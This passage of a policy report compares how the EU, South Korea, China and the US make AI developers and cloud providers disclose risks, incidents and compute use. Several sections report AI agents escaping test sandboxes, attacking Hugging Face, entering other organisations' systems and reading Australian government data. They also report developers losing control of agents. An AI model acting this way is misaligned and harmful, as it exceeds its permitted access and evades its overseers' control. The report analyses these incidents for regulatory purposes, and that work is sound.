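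The seller gives this information to the buyer along with the product. The buyer has good reasons to read it and, because it uses the model every day, has a fair chance of noticing when a stated limit is wrong. A compute provider is the developer's supplier. It can rent out chips without knowing what the model does badly, so it would have little reason to read the documents and almost no chance of spotting a mistake. A duty on compute providers would have to give them the motive to read that downstream firms already have. It could still cover things that downstream firms never see, such as the size of a training run or a model that the developer has not released.

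The Act uses one outside firm as a check on the developer. A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative verifies that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the developer chooses and pays the representative, and could presumably look for another if the first resigned.

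### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against cyber and physical threats. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to provide it. The code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

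Signatories must write a framework, much as large developers do in California, and give the AI Office a copy. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must also send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, describing the model's characteristics, the risks they assessed and what they did about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the report should cover external evaluations and that developers must update it as risks change. The public sees much less of this than in California, because signatories need only publish summaries of the framework and the report, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

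The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into days, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

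The theft of a model's weights, if it hurt nobody, would trigger a report within five days in Europe and possibly none in California. The two-day and five-day deadlines come from the Code, not from the Act itself as the law firm BCLP says, so a developer that has not signed the Code is bound only by the Act's vaguer wording. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, complains that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. Two signatories could therefore reach different conclusions about whether to report the same event.

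OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Article 53 of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code makes this quicker, but the AI Office can still disagree that a developer complies. CSET describes signing as bringing a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but Article 53 reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards.

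### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power its spokesman mentioned publicly in September after a series of incidents with AI agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out practical details, including how developers must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts (text on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page).

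The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, one set asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on the 26th, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to the 24th.

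Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says the Commission can fine a model developer for ignoring one, so silence would be risky. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the recipient of a simple request can choose not to answer.

A second round concerned specific incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into three organisations' systems during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said more detailed questions followed on 6 November. According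 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, these covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Relaying their reports would not have filled this gap, but a cloud company's records of unusual network traffic might have helped.

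Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some legal experts quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the developer's duties would begin only with the escape, when a risk assessment could no longer help prevent it. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which also covers risks from a model's development, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. For signatories, the Code's incident duties apply throughout the model's life cycle, according to act legal's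 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. By early December, the Commission had fined neither company. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

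### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet criteria for how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have full systemic-risk duties in the European Union but none of these safety duties in South Korea.

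The developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require the developer to publish these results, and sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an individual incident. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output, regardless of the scale of training.

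Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative, who submits their safety results to the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, whether in what it submits or by failing to submit, the law treats the foreign company as the offender.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its safety duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem. A fine this small is unlikely to worry a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP, so compliance probably depends more on the company's reputation and its relations with the ministry.

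### China

Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The companies submit a self-assessment, and the regulator publishes an entry in an online register. Rules on synthetic media extended the filing duty in 2023.

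China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for public services with the same kind of influence, which in practice includes most chatbots. The developer applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its assessment with supporting material, such as its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, called for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Many of the questions concern political and other prohibited content.

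A Chinese developer has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing before it can release its model, so the disclosure works much like a licence application. An American developer could publish a weak framework and release its model the same day. By the end of 2024, the Chinese regulator had listed 302 generative services. But the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so even a powerful and dangerous model may never be filed if only its developer's staff use it.

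A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed the process can usually use a simpler registration procedure. It must show users the model's name and filing number, so they can check that the filing exists but not read it. App stores must also make some checks before they list an AI app.

### Who sees what

In the EU's second row of the table, the entries for published summaries, frameworks and model reports apply to companies that have signed the Code. Neither column includes the documentation that European developers owe to downstream firms, because those firms receive it directly.

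| | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request; open-source models below systemic risk are exempt |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The above, a list of these models, and some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Notifications, full frameworks and model reports, incident reports |
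| South Korea | Notices that a product uses generative AI, and labels on its output | Results of risk assessment and safety measures for the largest models |
| China | Names and filing numbers of algorithms and generative services | Self-assessments, security assessments, test questions, keyword lists |

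## What do developers' own disclosures leave out?

California's disclosure law had been in force for seven months when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't even count them and can only compare what developers publish with what comes out through victims, journalists, lawsuits and a few independent audits.

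Developers omit facts, make claims that nobody else can check, and disclose some incidents late. Some developers are also outside the law's scope.

### Facts that developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a broad audit of what AI companies publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers collected the information on the other six.

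The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The fall in scores since 2024 is hard to interpret because the team changed many of the indicators and made several stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A high score doesn't mean a company handles catastrophic risk well, since the index also awards points for disclosing water use and the pay of data workers. The results came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they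 can't measure compliance with it.

Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and what happens to their models after release. The missing compute figures matter most for disclosure law, because every compute threshold depends on them. Most companies publish the results of their safety tests, but often in too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which can inflate a model's score.

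Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Incident reports can also lack detail, because the state laws require so few facts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what the public still did not know after the breach of Hugging Face in July: how secure OpenAI's test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and what safeguards it would add before resuming testing.

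### Models that developers use themselves

Developers disclose even less about the models they use in-house. California does not specify what its quarterly summaries must include about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts to disclose about any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can use the model too.

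| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on a few benchmarks, share of computing power spent on running them | Competitors learn about strategy or a new training run, and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, how much of their work a human expert reviews | Reveals proprietary methods and attracts criticism |
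| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat the developer's own safeguards, results of tests for misalignment | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment, less searching self-examination, and an excuse for rivals whose own rules are no worse |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. For companies that find the whole list too much, the proposal picks out four items:

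- the worrying behaviours that the developer monitors, and its planned responses
- the ways in which internal models are more capable than public ones
- the safety mitigations in place
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

A compute provider could not learn any of these four from its billing records. It might be able to partly check the share of computing power used for internal models, but that item did not make the short list.

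### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework, which calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released Codex without those safeguards. Doing so would breach SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

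OpenAI answered that its framework requires the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that Codex lacks it. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

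Publishing the framework lets anyone read it and take a side on its wording, but outsiders can't settle whether Codex has long-range autonomy. OpenAI itself has no definitive test for it and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The breach remains an allegation, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a court accepted OpenAI's defence, the duty to follow a framework might be rather weak. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but the developer could call a change a clarification and make it on the day it releases a model. Developers can also weaken their promises openly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped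 Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report on internal models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can be used against them later. That deters developers only if somebody eventually finds out the truth. Developers can also make honest mistakes. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could hardly have disclosed because it didn't know about them.

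Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

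### Reports that come late

The Hugging Face breach became public in stages during 2026:

| Date | Who knew or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity, as it later acknowledged. |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detected the breach and stopped it without OpenAI's help. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. |
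| 3 August | Fifteen states demanded more information from OpenAI. |
| 10 August | A California official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research published their findings. |
| End of September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena. |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI. |

OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It told the public within days of discovering the attack. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have made no difference, and neither would a shorter one, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. The delay came from poor monitoring, and under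 this rule a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report.

No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's clause on deceptive models could apply. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's more careful reading is that the clause excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skill. The clause also requires that the breach demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which they thought would be the hardest condition to show. A developer often needs to investigate an incident to decide whether it meets such conditions, but the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would not have settled the matter even if they had been in force.

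General laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, but OpenAI was not listed. State data breach laws apply when certain personal information is exposed, and the duty to notify would normally fall on the company that held the data, in this case Hugging Face.

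An intrusion in Australia took longer to become public. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). On 1 October OpenAI told CBS News that it had notified affected organisations, but gave no dates. SB 53 would probably not have required a report here either, since reading a government's data injures nobody. A law that puts the duty on the victim could also fail here, because a government department can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

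California also says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor. But it gave the figure to an office that was already investigating it and could issue subpoenas. Even so, the state says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

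The lawsuit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general laws rather than on SB 53's disclosure duties. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. It is also seeking the profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders to change the company's practices. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

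### Developers outside the law's scope

In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its flagship model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold at which the state disclosure duties begin. Yet AI21 scored 66 in the 2025 transparency index, well above every company in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. This pattern suggests that a business partner may be able to get information that no law requires developers to disclose, though Wan and colleagues don't prove that customers caused the openness.

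A large developer can be covered by SB 53 and still have nothing it must report. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed models escaping containment, and warned that the others' silence did little to show that they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed a similar incident within days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the three companies' incidents triggered the law's reporting requirement.

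### How much should stay secret?

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A sudden change in how a company uses its chips can reveal a new training run to competitors months before release. A description of a monitoring system can help an attacker get around it, and details of an unrepaired software flaw can help criminals exploit it. A company that must publish whatever it finds may also decide to look less hard. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

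However, other companies may have the same weaknesses and can't fix them without knowing about them. OpenAI gave this reason when it published its preliminary findings in July, saying in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that it wanted "to help defenders understand what happened". Outside experts also raised useful questions within days, which they could not have done if only a state agency had known. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

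Most arguments for secrecy apply much less to telling a regulator in confidence than to publication. California's legislators made roughly this distinction when they moved assessments of internal use from public to confidential disclosure. But the same round of amendments also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade secrets are a poor reason for that change, since incident reports are confidential anyway.

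Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice while it deals with an incident and a fuller report afterwards. It could also publish the date, the organisations affected and when it told them, without revealing anything that would help an attacker. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to strengthen the outside evaluators and assessors who could check the confidential details.

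## What do governments already require of cloud providers and other intermediaries?

A government that doubts a developer's statements might consult the billing records of the developer's cloud provider. So far, governments have wanted such records mostly for other reasons. The American duties on compute providers grew out of efforts to stop foreign hackers and Chinese companies from using American hardware, and most of them never took effect. The most important one that did is a rule on data centres outside the United States, which dates from 19 November 2026.

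### American proposals from 2021 to 2025

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which governments first developed for banks, require companies to check a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Department of Commerce to write similar rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers abroad who rented American servers under false names and abandoned them before investigators could trace them.

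President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. Besides the test results it demanded from developers, it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to tell the government its location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. The order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

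The requirement to report computing clusters was in force for about a year. The Commerce Department began collecting the reports in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The reports were confidential, so it is hard to say what officials learned from them.

The duty to report foreign customers could not take effect without a regulation. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed one that combined this duty with the identity checks from Trump's order. Cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and find out who really owned the account. These checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a Portuguese bakery renting a server for its website as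 well as an AI developer. Companies would also have had to ask American customers for some information, to determine which customers were foreign.

Many customers buy cloud services from a reseller rather than directly from the provider. Under the proposal, providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to stop dealing with those that didn't. If a reseller's customer started a reportable training run, the reseller would have told the provider, which would have told BIS. The report would have covered the size and dates of the run, which a provider can estimate, as well as the customer's training practices and how it protected its model, which the provider would mostly have had to ask the customer about.

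In September 2024 BIS proposed making the order's other reports quarterly. An American company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within the next six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second. BIS would then have sent the company questions on matters such as cybersecurity, ownership of the model's weights and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It would have covered a cloud company with a large enough cluster, but that company could have answered the questions on safety tests only if it also developed models.

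That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, the state's current disclosure law. The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to check any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Operators would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years in case the attorney general asked for them. They would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the computers running the customer's models. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to the customer checks, but legislators left the checks out of SB 53 when they passed it a year later.

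President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the cluster reports and left the September proposal without the order it was meant to carry out. The status of the January proposal is less clear, because its identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he did not revoke. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, still described those checks as a draft ten days after the revocation, and BIS has apparently never issued a final version.

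### The remote access rule

American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but until recently those companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

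In mid-November BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to close this route. The rule took effect at once, but the public can comment on it until January. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

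The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, controls the hardware. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), chips installed inside the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

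#### Whose use counts

The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company.

The rule also covers indirect use. According to its preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary when a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. On a literal reading, this could include a French developer that sells its finished model to a single Chinese client, and the developer's cloud provider would have to know about that client.

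#### How much computing power

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export controls. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

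12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

By the National Law Review's estimate, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s would also exceed the threshold.

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP measures how much work goes into one model. The two can be compared by assuming, as before, that each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second:

758 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second

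10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over ten years

A Chinese company that rented just enough H100s to bring a data centre under the rule would pay about $20 million a year, at $3 an hour per chip. With those chips, it would take about one year to reach the European Union's training compute threshold for systemic risk, and about ten years to reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

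Individual customers can be much smaller than that, because the rule counts all covered companies' access at a data centre together. Ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold, although any one of them would need about a century to perform 10^26 FLOP. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about 130 times this one. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, let companies ship each customer more than twice this threshold's computing power every year without a licence.

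Data centres that share resources and workloads as a unified whole count as one, even if the link between them is purely digital. So 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked data centre in Jakarta could together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered companies from the rest.

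#### Records of customer checks

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but in export law this includes awareness that such use is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must get information from the foreign data centre about its customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the centre's customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before it ships. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS expects sellers to keep records of all this.

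The information passes through two intermediaries. The data centre gives it to the chip seller, which gives it to BIS if asked. The provision does not require anyone to report regularly to BIS on a data centre's customers, so it is closer to the record keeping that Heim and colleagues described than to reporting. The data centre has a strong motive to cooperate, since it may not get more chips if it refuses. But the seller mostly has to rely on what the data centre says about who its customers are, and the data centre has to rely on what those customers told it about their owners.

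BIS had already tried a similar check inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales of certain chips to China, requires buyers to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The requirement has had little practical use so far. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips Commerce approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned.

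Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. Sellers don't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the destination, and the type, number and total processing performance (TPP) of the chips.

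#### Changes of use after export

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes an American chip that sits legally in an overseas data centre while a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chip, although the chip never moves. If a German data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and leases 800 of them to a Chinese company two years later, the operator needs an American licence for the lease, even if another company imported the chips. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

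Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define a significant volume, though 12,000,000 TPP seems the obvious guess. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it, so even one that applies promptly could be in breach if BIS is slow to decide.

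#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre may provide unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online shop, for example, could rent chips in Thailand to suggest shoes to its customers. The system may not do anything else, such as generate text, images or software. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS.

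This is the only part of the provision that depends on what the customer's AI does. The seller must be sure that the chips are used only for recommendations, even though they are in another company's data centre and serve a client that is not the seller's own. A bill for chip-hours would look the same if the chips were training a chatbot.

### The dispute over authority and past conduct

BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and questions whether the existing one supports every part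 of the interim final rule.

BIS probably has a stronger legal basis for imposing duties on chip sellers than on data centres. A seller's duty arises from a shipment, and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. When a data centre in Germany accepts a new customer, no chip is shipped, so BIS has to argue that a change in who uses a chip counts as a transfer. The legal basis for the 90-day licences is even more doubtful. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition they would lift.

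The rule's interpretation of earlier requirements has caused at least as much alarm. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another covered country. Many sellers took "entity" to mean the company that received the chips. BIS now maintains that the phrase always included a company that remotely rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells anyone who broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to disclose the violation voluntarily.

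A data centre can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a Chinese company exceeds the half share but provides only 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold. One with 10,000 that rents out 1,000 is far below half but provides 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold.

If the prohibition already existed in 2024, as BIS claims, a company that sold chips to the smaller data centre that year may have broken the law. The National Law Review article mocks BIS's claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions significant but contestable. If BIS tried to punish such a sale, the seller would presumably cite the 2009 opinion and argue that it had no fair warning. Nvidia seems to have anticipated the risk. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* relays a Financial Times report that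 during the summer Nvidia's sales staff verbally told foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

### What Congress might add

The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The department would not then have to treat a new customer as a movement of chips in order to require a licence. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

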